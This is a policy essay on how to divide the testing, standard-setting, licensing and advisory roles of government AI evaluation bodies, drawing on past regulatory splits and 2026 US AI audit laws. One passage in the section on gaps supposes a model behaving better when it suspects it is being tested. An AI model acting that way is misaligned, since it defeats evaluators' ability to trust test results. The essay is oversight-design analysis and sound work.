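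Both readings were plausible, and the appeals courts had split over whose should prevail in such disputes, with three siding with the Secretary of Labor and four, including the one that heard this case, with the commission. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991) that the secretary's reading prevails if it is reasonable. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that the people who wrote a rule know best what it was for, and that they see far more workplaces than the commission, which hears only about the fines that employers contest. If the commission could choose its own reading, two bodies would be making policy, when Congress had wanted one to be accountable for it. The commission could still establish the facts and reject an unreasonable reading.

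It took more than 20 years to settle whose reading of workplace safety rules prevails, and Marshall limited the ruling to this one statute. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court told judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous after close study. A legislature that divides AI oversight therefore can't assume that courts will defer to the body that wrote the standard. If one body wrote the standard for hacking tests and another judged the results, they could easily disagree about what counts as a "hardened" network, the point left open in the UK institute's December test.

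A separate tribunal can also be left unable to decide cases. The review commission needs two members to do so, and from April 2023 it went more than two years without them. The equivalent commission for mine safety faced a constitutional challenge, part of a wider campaign against tribunals within the executive branch. The challenge failed on procedural grounds in August 2026, as Guillén (2026) reports in *Challenge to mine safety commission fizzles on procedural grounds*.

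### Accident investigators and the transport department

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began work in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA writes and enforces air safety rules, so an NTSB investigator looking into a plane crash might have to criticise another part of the same department.

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The crew landed safely, and the National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door's lock and to the cabin floor, which had partly collapsed. The FAA let the manufacturer make improvements voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

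Later that year Congress took the board out of the department, reasoning that nobody could properly investigate the government's transport agencies while belonging to one of them. But the board had given sound advice about the DC-10 while still inside the department, and the failure was that the FAA didn't follow it. Congress partly dealt with this too, by requiring the transport secretary to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days.

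The board has become one of the most respected investigators of its kind, and it has long reported that the organisations it addresses adopt more than four in five of its recommendations. That figure counts trivial and expensive changes equally, and the expensive ones can take as long as the silica rule did. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for systems that stop trains automatically. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

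The board is independent of ministers but still depends on companies. It has only about 400 staff, so it relies on experts from manufacturers and airlines in its investigations, much as AI testers rely on developers. Unlike most AI testers, it can demand the evidence it needs, and it routinely publishes its reports. If the October ruling on Alvin Brown's dismissal stands, it will become clear how much the board's candour depended on its members' job security.

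### Separating promotion from safety

The best-known splits dealt with a different conflict, in which an agency had to keep an industry safe while also helping it grow or collecting money from it. Britain's agriculture ministry had the same conflict over BSE. The safety regulators these splits created usually kept research, rule-writing and enforcement together.

| Case | Did the split part promotion or revenue from safety? | Did it part research or investigation from rule-writing? |
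|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety, 1970 | No | Yes |
| US accident investigation, 1974 | No | Yes |
| US nuclear power, 1974 | Yes | No, the regulator gained its own research office |
| US offshore oil, 2010–11 | Yes | No |
| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Yes | No, the regulator absorbed its technical and advisory bodies |

These cases are therefore better evidence about where to put an AI institute than about whether it should both test models and write standards. They are most relevant to institutes inside ministries that promote the technology industry, to the AI Office, and to the American centre's duty to resist foreign regulation.

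#### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to develop civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Critics accused the commission for years of neglecting safety, as Carrigan (2012) recounts in *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard dissertation on regulators that also have other jobs. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted reactors' emergency cooling systems would work.

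In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new energy research agency took over promoting nuclear power, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over rules, licences and inspections. Congress also gave the NRC a research office, so that it wouldn't have to rely on the agency promoting nuclear power for evidence about safety. An independent committee of experts, set up in the 1950s, continued to review licence applications and publish its advice.

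Many of the NRC's staff came from the old commission and brought their habits with them. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny concluded that the NRC still had some of the old commission's promotional outlook and was too preoccupied with licensing new plants. The NRC then tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Emergency shutdowns, a rough sign of how well operators run a plant, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

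The split didn't end the pull towards industry. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection. When workers inspected the reactor in 2002, they found that acid had eaten a hole almost through its steel lid. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency's managers had wanted to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. In 2024 Congress moved partway back towards the old arrangement by telling the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

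#### Japan after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear oversight was largely split among three bodies. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated the plants, a separate technical organisation helped inspect them, and a Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office advised the government and double-checked the regulator's work. But the regulator was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power.

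The separate adviser was a poor safeguard. In the early 1990s one of its working groups considered whether nuclear plants should be able to survive a long loss of electricity, and asked the power companies to draft an explanation of why the plants need not. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant for days, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

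Japanese ministers first planned a new agency under the environment ministry. In 2012 parliament went further and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a legally independent commission still attached to that ministry for administration. It took over the work of the old regulator and the advisory commission, and in 2014 it absorbed the technical organisation. Japan thus separated regulation from the promotion of nuclear power and brought testing, standards and technical advice together in one body.

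The new authority has been much stricter. It wrote tougher standards in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster had restarted. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart under the new standards for the first time, because of a possible active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

The authority still relies on the companies for evidence. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have improperly selected earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, whose safety the authority had spent years reviewing. A whistleblower had alerted the authority, whose staff hadn't spotted the problem themselves despite their independence from the economy ministry.

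#### The offshore oil regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, sold leases for offshore drilling, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and led to a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the service because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". A separate office for collecting revenue opened in October 2010. A year later the department divided the rest into one bureau for leasing and another for safety.

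The case against the old service looked strong. Investigators had found that inspectors in Louisiana accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sports events from oil companies. Staff in a revenue programme had gone to parties with industry contacts, and two had sexual relationships with them. Because more drilling meant more revenue, the reason the service had been lax about safety seemed obvious.

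Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017), which grew out of his dissertation, challenges this explanation. In the dissertation, he shows that the service had already kept revenue collection well apart from offshore regulation, in separate divisions with the revenue staff mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff in Louisiana. He studied decades of congressional hearings and budgets and found little sign that one job had crowded out the other. The worst scandal also came from the revenue side, which had no part in regulating rigs.

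One division handled both leasing and safety, and Carrigan accepts that this made it possible for development to override safety. But he attributes the service's preference for development mainly to politicians and the public, who wanted more domestic oil. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure.

The Interior Department had also divided leasing and regulation between two agencies until 1982, but they coordinated so badly that it combined the work in one service. Within the new service, it kept revenue collection separate from offshore operations because scientists at the US Geological Survey had previously neglected to collect what oil companies owed. This separation made it harder for the two divisions to work together where they needed to. According to Carrigan, most of the service's troubles before 2010 concerned revenue and came from this poor coordination.

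His account fits what happened after the split fairly well. The new safety bureau hired more inspectors and issued stricter rules. But in 2016 Congress's auditors found that it still used investigation policies from before the disaster and that its continuing reorganisation had not fixed old weaknesses. The bureau tightened its well-control rules in 2016, relaxed them in 2019 under President Trump and partly restored them in 2023 under President Biden. It had no competing duties in leasing or revenue collection, but it still belonged to a department whose head the president appoints.

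### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Case studies can't show whether regulators with several jobs generally do worse, so Carrigan also compared agencies across the US federal government. He used ratings of nearly every federal programme that the White House budget office made with the agencies between 2002 and 2008, under President George W. Bush. For each agency, he averaged the part of the ratings that measured whether programmes met their goals, giving more weight to programmes with more funding. His data cover 1,062 programmes at 144 agencies.

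| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

On average, regulators that also did other work scored nine points below the remaining agencies. The gap hardly changed when Carrigan accounted for each agency's funding and political leaning, or when he compared agencies within the same department. His main estimate is 9.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 17, so the difference is probably real but could be small.

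These agencies don't appear to have sacrificed regulation to their other work, since their regulatory programmes scored an average of 49.0, compared with 48.2 for the rest. In a staff survey, 29% of their employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Confused priorities may therefore explain some of the agencies' shortfall, but most of it remained after allowing for that difference.

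The ratings are open to question because the executive branch was rating its own work, as a review of the book for the Cato Institute points out, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored noticeably higher under a conservative president. Carrigan replies that this would distort his result only if the raters were also biased against agencies that mix regulation with other work, which seems unlikely. A more serious limitation is that the scores show only whether programmes met their stated goals, and a regulator could meet its goals every year and still miss the one failure that matters. Congress may also give several jobs to agencies whose work is already harder, in which case splitting them might not raise their scores.

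In a follow-up article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan found that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. This may be the most useful result for AI, because an institute that tests a developer's model, writes the test method and advises ministers on the results can be critical of the developer in all three jobs, whereas one that tests American models and also defends them against foreign regulators has to be critical of developers in one job and supportive in the other.

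His main comparison has little relevance to most AI institutes, because they don't regulate. The AI Office, which both regulates AI companies and promotes AI, is the kind of agency he found to do worse.

### Why it is hard to credit the split

Governments often reorganise an agency just after a major accident, when they also add funding, appoint new leaders and tighten rules. Within about two years of the Fukushima accident, Japan introduced a new regulator, new standards and a new law, while nearly all its reactors stood idle. After Deepwater Horizon, the US government halted deepwater drilling for months, and BP's enormous bills gave every other oil company a reason to be careful. If safety improved, the reorganisation could have been the least important cause.

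A period without major accidents after a split is also weak evidence that the split worked, because such accidents are rare anyway. Suppose an industry has one every 30 years on average. If a reorganisation changes nothing, the chance of ten years without an accident is e^(−10/30), or about 72%. If it halves the risk, the chance rises only to e^(−10/60), or about 85%. Ten years without an accident are therefore about 1.2 times as likely if the reorganisation halved the risk as if it changed nothing. That ratio would take about 66 accident-free years to reach three.

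American nuclear power is a rare case in which the effects of splitting an agency can be distinguished from those of an accident. No major reactor accident had prompted Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission, and four years later the Kemeny inquiry found that the old attitudes persisted. After Three Mile Island, the government kept the NRC as a single commission, but the regulator and the industry changed their practices and the plants became more reliable. The accident evidently changed more than the split did, although a regulator that still had to promote nuclear power might have responded less firmly.

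A regulator's decisions in difficult cases can be more informative than its accident record. The refusal at Tsuruga prevented a company from using a reactor, which suggests that Japan's new authority is willing to act against the industry. But the authority was also applying much tougher standards than its predecessor, so even this decision can't show how much of the change came from leaving the economy ministry.

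## Ways to separate the functions and what they cost

Breaking up an agency usually takes a new law, and the nuclear and offshore cases suggest that it doesn't reliably change how officials behave. Governments have easier ways to keep conflicting jobs apart. These range from a rule about which staff may work on which model to the most drastic option, in which the state stops testing and licenses private organisations to do it. An arrangement that keeps ministers out of a test may give companies more influence over it, so more separation isn't always better.

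### From disclosure to outside testers

The lightest rule makes officials declare their interests and stay away from any model those interests touch. A November 2026 paper by Kalkar and colleagues on independent verification organisations (IVOs) sets out a detailed plan for dividing this work. It would bar evaluators from testing a company's models if they or a close relative own shares in the company. This rule doesn't help with an interest the whole institute shares, such as its need for the developer's next model, because any colleague who took over would have the same interest. In a small team, recusal may also remove the only people who can do the job. If three of an institute's four specialists in biological weapons used to work for the developer, a strict rule would leave only one to test its models.

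Disclosing a conflict of interest without recusal can make advice more biased. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid some advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers inflated their advice more when this incentive was disclosed, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

Staff moves need their own rule, since a tester who hopes to work for a company may judge its models leniently. Making testers wait six months before joining a company whose models they have evaluated would weaken that temptation. But few companies employ testers, so the institute would probably have to pay them while they waited. At a salary of $200,000, that is $100,000 for each person who leaves.

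An institute can go further by giving conflicting jobs to separate teams and restricting contact between them, much as section 554(d) does for American agencies. The people who set a threshold or draft advice to ministers would not see a result until the testers had signed it off, and everyone would have to record any conversation about a test in progress. An adviser could then no longer secretly pressure a tester, and nobody could adjust a threshold to fit a score. The restriction only needs to last as long as the test. Between tests the teams should talk freely, because the people who write test methods need to know what went wrong in earlier tests.

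Separate teams within one body still share a director, who sets their budgets and can tell them what a minister wants to hear. The body also needs enough specialists to staff both teams, and a small institute may not have them.

A law could protect the chief evaluator against pressure from superiors. It would give the official a fixed term, control over which models to test and a duty to publish the results by a deadline, and would allow dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. An administration that wanted to halt the reports, as American officials did in June 2026, would have to break the law or persuade the legislature to change it. *Slaughter* makes the protection from dismissal doubtful in the US, so an American law should rely more on the duty to publish, which would bind whoever held the job.

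The duty achieves little if the company can veto publication. It is safer to list the permitted reasons for withholding a passage, such as trade secrets or public safety, and let someone other than the company settle disputes. A minister who can't dismiss the evaluator can still choose a loyal one or cut the budget, so the legislature should approve the appointment and fund the office for several years at a time. Even with these safeguards, the evaluator could test models against a standard its own office wrote, and it would need developers' cooperation unless the law gave it a right of access.

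Separate agencies give each function its own head and budget. An evaluator can then publish a finding that the standard-setter dislikes, as NIOSH did with silica. But the agencies may answer to the same president and recruit from the same companies, and one can ignore another's findings for decades. A legal duty to reply in writing would at least make that visible.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that a federally funded research centre evaluate models and develop benchmarks for the Commerce Department. Such a centre is a private organisation that works for the government under a long-term contract, so it falls between a government office and an outside tester. It could compete with industry for staff more easily than a government office can. But the department would presumably set its tasks and decide whether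 to renew the contract, and the centre would be testing models with methods it had developed itself.

Licensing outside testers is a strong defence against pressure from ministers because the government doesn't run the tests, and ministers find it harder to suppress a result they never controlled. Several testers can also examine the same model. Pressure from companies may get worse, though. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues expect the same of AI evaluators if developers choose and pay them, and the factory auditors in Gujarat behaved similarly. Outside testing is therefore a strong defence against industry pressure only if someone other than the developer picks and pays the tester. Outside testers also can't easily run tests that depend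 on state secrets.

### Four principles for outside testing

Kalkar and colleagues base their plan on four principles. An evaluator's findings are evidence, and others decide what to do about them. Those who write the rules don't apply them, those who apply the rules don't police themselves, and those who pay for evaluations don't control them. The work would be divided roughly as follows:

| Body | Its job | What it must not do |
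|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Decides which risks and uses require an outside evaluation | Evaluate |
| Standards bodies | Write the criteria and set minimum requirements for methods | Evaluate |
| IVOs | Test a system and report the evidence | Decide the legal consequences, or sell advice to the companies they evaluate |
| Designation and oversight body | Approves, inspects and suspends IVOs | Evaluate |
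| Fund administrator | Collects companies' fees, then assigns and pays IVOs | See the findings |
| Arbitration authority | Settles disputes over access to information | Take either side's part |
| Regulators and courts | Decide what a finding means in law | Leave that decision to the IVO |

Before a test, the IVO would record its question, its methods and the evidence it needs, and would have to justify any later change. If the company withheld something important, the IVO could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company couldn't pass by withholding evidence. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a shorter statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits. That statement may contain less than the UK institute published in December.

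Kalkar and colleagues argue briefly that the designating body should not evaluate models, to avoid conflicts of interest. Suppose the body tests a model and finds its safeguards adequate, and an IVO then finds a way round them. The body can admit that it missed something, or it can decide that the IVO's method was faulty and review its licence. IVOs that want to keep their licences will learn to agree with the body. Nobody would inspect the body's own tests. The EU prevents the same problem by barring notifying authorities from doing the testers' work.

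Inspectors who never run tests may be poor judges of them. To address this, the plan would have the oversight body review a random selection of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that attract credible complaints. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body, checks the auditors of American public companies in roughly this way. If a company disputed a finding, the fund would pay a different IVO to look again. This seems workable, though the oversight body would still need to hire some people who could have been good testers.

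The plan's funding arrangement is a weak point. The fund administrator would have its own governors but would sit inside the designation body, so an IVO would depend on one institution for both its licence and its income. The plan also relies on many bodies that, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, don't yet exist or have no mandate for the work.

### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' September memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system with fewer institutions. One federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. As in Kalkar and colleagues' plan, developers could no longer choose a lenient auditor.

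A single clearinghouse would be quicker to set up, but it would have even more power over auditors, because it would control both their accreditation and their paid work, with no separately governed fund. More importantly, its fees would be voluntary, whereas Kalkar and colleagues want legislation that makes companies pay. A developer that expects a bad result has the least reason to join a voluntary scheme. Existing voluntary funds also depend on their donors' willingness to keep giving. For example, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is funded through an independent trust, but the trust relies on Meta to top it up.

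The federation argues for private auditors partly on constitutional grounds. It expects *Slaughter* and other recent rulings to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies, so it wants Congress to have federal agencies supervise private auditors instead. This would give the president less direct control over test results. But if the clearinghouse were a federal agency, the president could probably still replace the people who decide which auditors to accredit.

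Finance also offers a precedent for keeping standard-writing separate, since neither the company nor its auditor writes the rules alone. *Financial Assurance*, from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, describes how private bodies lead the writing of accounting and auditing standards while regulators contribute and oversee the process.

### Who sets, licenses and tests in the new laws

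American legislators have started to create such systems. Most separate licensing from testing but take less care over who sets the standard.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as IVOs. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency considers existing standards when it writes its criteria, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies don't have to use an IVO, and an IVO may take payment from a company it assesses as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

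According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have had a state commission write both the standards for assessing AI systems and the criteria for IVOs. The original bill would have let a developer with a certified model claim a presumption in court that it had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. A lenient tester can do less damage as a result, but companies have less reason to hire a strict one.

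In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to make audits compulsory, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law names no body to approve them. The law also requires each developer to write and follow its own safety framework, so much of the audit will probably check whether the company followed its own rules.

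Connecticut comes closer to fully separating the functions. Under a pilot in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five organisations. According to Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, the state sets the safety outcomes, the approved organisations check whether a system meets them, and companies take part voluntarily. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. An outside institute will evaluate the pilot, which should show whether the approved organisations can find enough customers when nobody has to hire them.

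#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs and set minimum requirements for their assessments and for developers' safety frameworks. Applicants for a license would propose their own methods. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed IVO and get a report at least every six months.

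The bill as introduced never mentions CAISI, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. However, Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would certify the auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues also give it a role in the bill. The Under Secretary would write rules and license testers without testing anything, which avoids the conflict that most concerns Kalkar and colleagues.

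Some of the bill's safeguards are good. The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The Under Secretary could review the redactions and order a repeat assessment to check a finding. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

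But the developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, and people harmed by a model could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct. Under the bill, IVOs would also judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, which isn't really testing. A private firm might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against the chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. Kalkar and colleagues would leave that decision to legislators and regulators.

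The Commerce Secretary would have the power to stop a model, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, without Senate confirmation. According to the LessWrong post, the bill also gives the new office no appropriation and no special hiring powers, although its main rules would be due within 180 days.

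LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so it will probably lapse in January. If Congress passed it, the bill would block new state requirements for audits of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of its Democratic sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets.

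#### The draft that joins everything

An earlier draft by the same sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have the American centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), both write the frameworks and license the evaluators, called IVOs. The centre would also develop voluntary standards, evaluate American and foreign models, and advise the president. It would set IVOs' standards of practice, discipline them, review their reports and refer violations to the Attorney General. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO.

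There is a reasonable case for having CAISI license IVOs, because it already has people who know how to test models and a new licensing office would have to find some. The draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and removed its limit of 15 specially paid experts. But an IVO that disagreed with CAISI's evaluation would be contradicting the body that licensed it and wrote the standards it used. CAISI could also charge IVOs fees up to the cost of its work, which would give it some financial interest in keeping them in business.

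The draft has the same limits as H.R. 9363 on publishing company information or using it for regulation. These limits protect any "covered entity", which includes organisations that can evaluate advanced AI, so they might apply to the IVOs' own audit reports. That would be hard to reconcile with CAISI's duty to refer violations for enforcement, so Congress would need to clarify whether the reports are covered.

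The draft is still a discussion document, but the FRONTIER Act turned one part of it into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who sets the standard | Who licenses testers | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | IVOs propose methods, the state sets criteria for IVOs | Government Operations Agency | IVOs, if a company hires one |
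| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | The law and the developer's own framework | Nobody | An auditor the developer hires |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted 2026 | The state | Department of Consumer Protection | Up to five approved organisations, for companies that opt in |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Under Secretary sets minimums, IVOs propose methods | Under Secretary | An IVO the developer retains |
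| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | CAISI | CAISI | CAISI and IVOs |

### How many testers a split costs

The main drawback of dividing an institute is that it leaves less money for specialists. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, the American centre's $10 million pays for 33 people. If every separate body needs four people for management, finance, legal work and security, one body could employ 29 specialists, while three bodies could employ only 21 between them.

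The loss of testers is larger than that. Suppose a body that writes standards or gives advice needs two specialists in each of four fields, so that they can check each other's judgement. A joined institute could handle both standards and advice with one group of eight, while separate bodies would need eight each, or sixteen in total.

| Annual budget | Total staff | Specialists in one body | Specialists in three bodies | Testers in one body | Testers in three bodies |
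|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 33 | 29 | 21 | 21 | 5 |
| $20 million | 66 | 62 | 54 | 54 | 38 |
| $100 million | 333 | 329 | 321 | 321 | 305 |

Splitting a $10 million institute into three bodies removes about three-quarters of its testers and leaves too few to put two in each field. The same split removes 30% of testers at $20 million and 5% at $100 million. These figures assume four administrators in each body. Four could hardly run a body of 300 people, but a higher number changes the result little. With twelve in each body, splitting the $100 million institute would remove 24 of its 321 specialists.

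These figures assume each function needs a new body. If a ministry already has policy officials or a country already has a standards agency, the institute can hand over a function without paying for another finance department. The receiving body still needs a few people who understand the tests.

### Delay, access and gaps

A second testing team would cost little to run, but equipping it would be expensive. The UK institute's 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, but preparing the range took five months. If four people worked on it full time, at $300,000 a year each, their time alone cost $500,000. Two teams could sensibly share a range if the second team checked the set-up for itself and didn't repeat the first team's mistakes.

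Access to the model is harder to share. Each team that holds an unreleased model with its safeguards off gives attackers another place to steal it from, and the developer has to help each team get started. Developers could fairly complain if three public bodies asked separately for the same access. A single secure facility that several teams can use would resolve most of that complaint.

Dividing the work also causes delays. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If an evaluator, a standards body and an adviser each took three weeks, one after another, they would finish in nine weeks, and the developer might already have replaced the model. Under the FRONTIER Act's schedule, a developer could release three models between routine reports, although an IVO would have to report sooner if it found that its earlier conclusions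 no longer held.

If separate bodies do the testing, standards and advice, some dangers might fall outside all of their remits. Suppose a tester notices that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. The published standard has no measure for this, so the tester leaves it out of the official result. The standards body is waiting for evidence that the problem is common, and the adviser only passes on official results. In a single institute, one director would have to decide what to do. A divided system needs a law that makes one body responsible for any danger the others don't cover. The tester makes sense for this role because it will usually notice first.

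### A design for a small institute

An institute with $10 million and 33 people should remain one body and hand over some decisions rather than split its staff. It should first hand the choice of threshold to a minister or a small public committee, who would set it before each series of tests, after the testers had explained what they could measure. This would take almost nobody away from testing. Next, it should leave policy recommendations to ministry officials who already do that kind of work. The institute would publish its findings and explain them to these officials. It would also hand over any duty to promote the industry or oppose foreign rules.

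The testers would keep writing test methods, because nobody else could yet do it as well as they do. They would file each protocol with an outside body, such as the national audit office. A chief evaluator would serve a fixed five-year term and would have to publish each result within 30 days. If security required a delay, the institute would still have to disclose that the report existed and who had ordered the delay.

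The legislature should set the institute's budget for three years at a time, and the institute should take no fees or seconded staff from developers. The institute would also set aside $300,000 a year, the cost of one specialist, to have a foreign institute or outside team repeat a few tests on its equipment. The audit office would pick these tests at random. Without the repeat tests, a chief evaluator who wanted to please developers could do so for five years with little chance of anyone noticing.

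### A design for a large institute

A government with $100 million a year to spend should first move evaluation into its own agency. This would separate the testers from the people who write binding standards, license outside evaluators and advise ministers. In the US, it would also strengthen the chief evaluator's claim to protection from dismissal. The new agency would still need a legal right of access to models, but another agency should enforce that right, because enforcement powers would weaken the chief evaluator's claim.

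Three bodies could employ 321 specialists, of whom about 230 might work for the evaluator, 50 for a standards office and 41 for a licensing office. The evaluator would keep two teams able to test the same model, and neither would see the other's result until both had finished. It would concentrate on tests that need secret information and leave most other tests to outside firms.

The licensing office would approve those firms and run no tests. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from developers, assign a firm to each model and pay that firm. The evaluator would repeat a random fifth of the firms' tests, the same share that researchers rechecked in Gujarat, and send the results to the licensing office. This would give the office evidence about the firms' work without putting it in competition with them.

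The standards office could open last. Until the testing methods were stable, the evaluator's staff would keep drafting them, but a minister would set the thresholds by regulation from the start. Once outside teams could follow a method and get matching results, the standards office would take over that method and borrow testers whenever it needed revising. Each body would have 30 days to answer a formal recommendation from another, and the evaluator could issue a public warning without waiting for the others.
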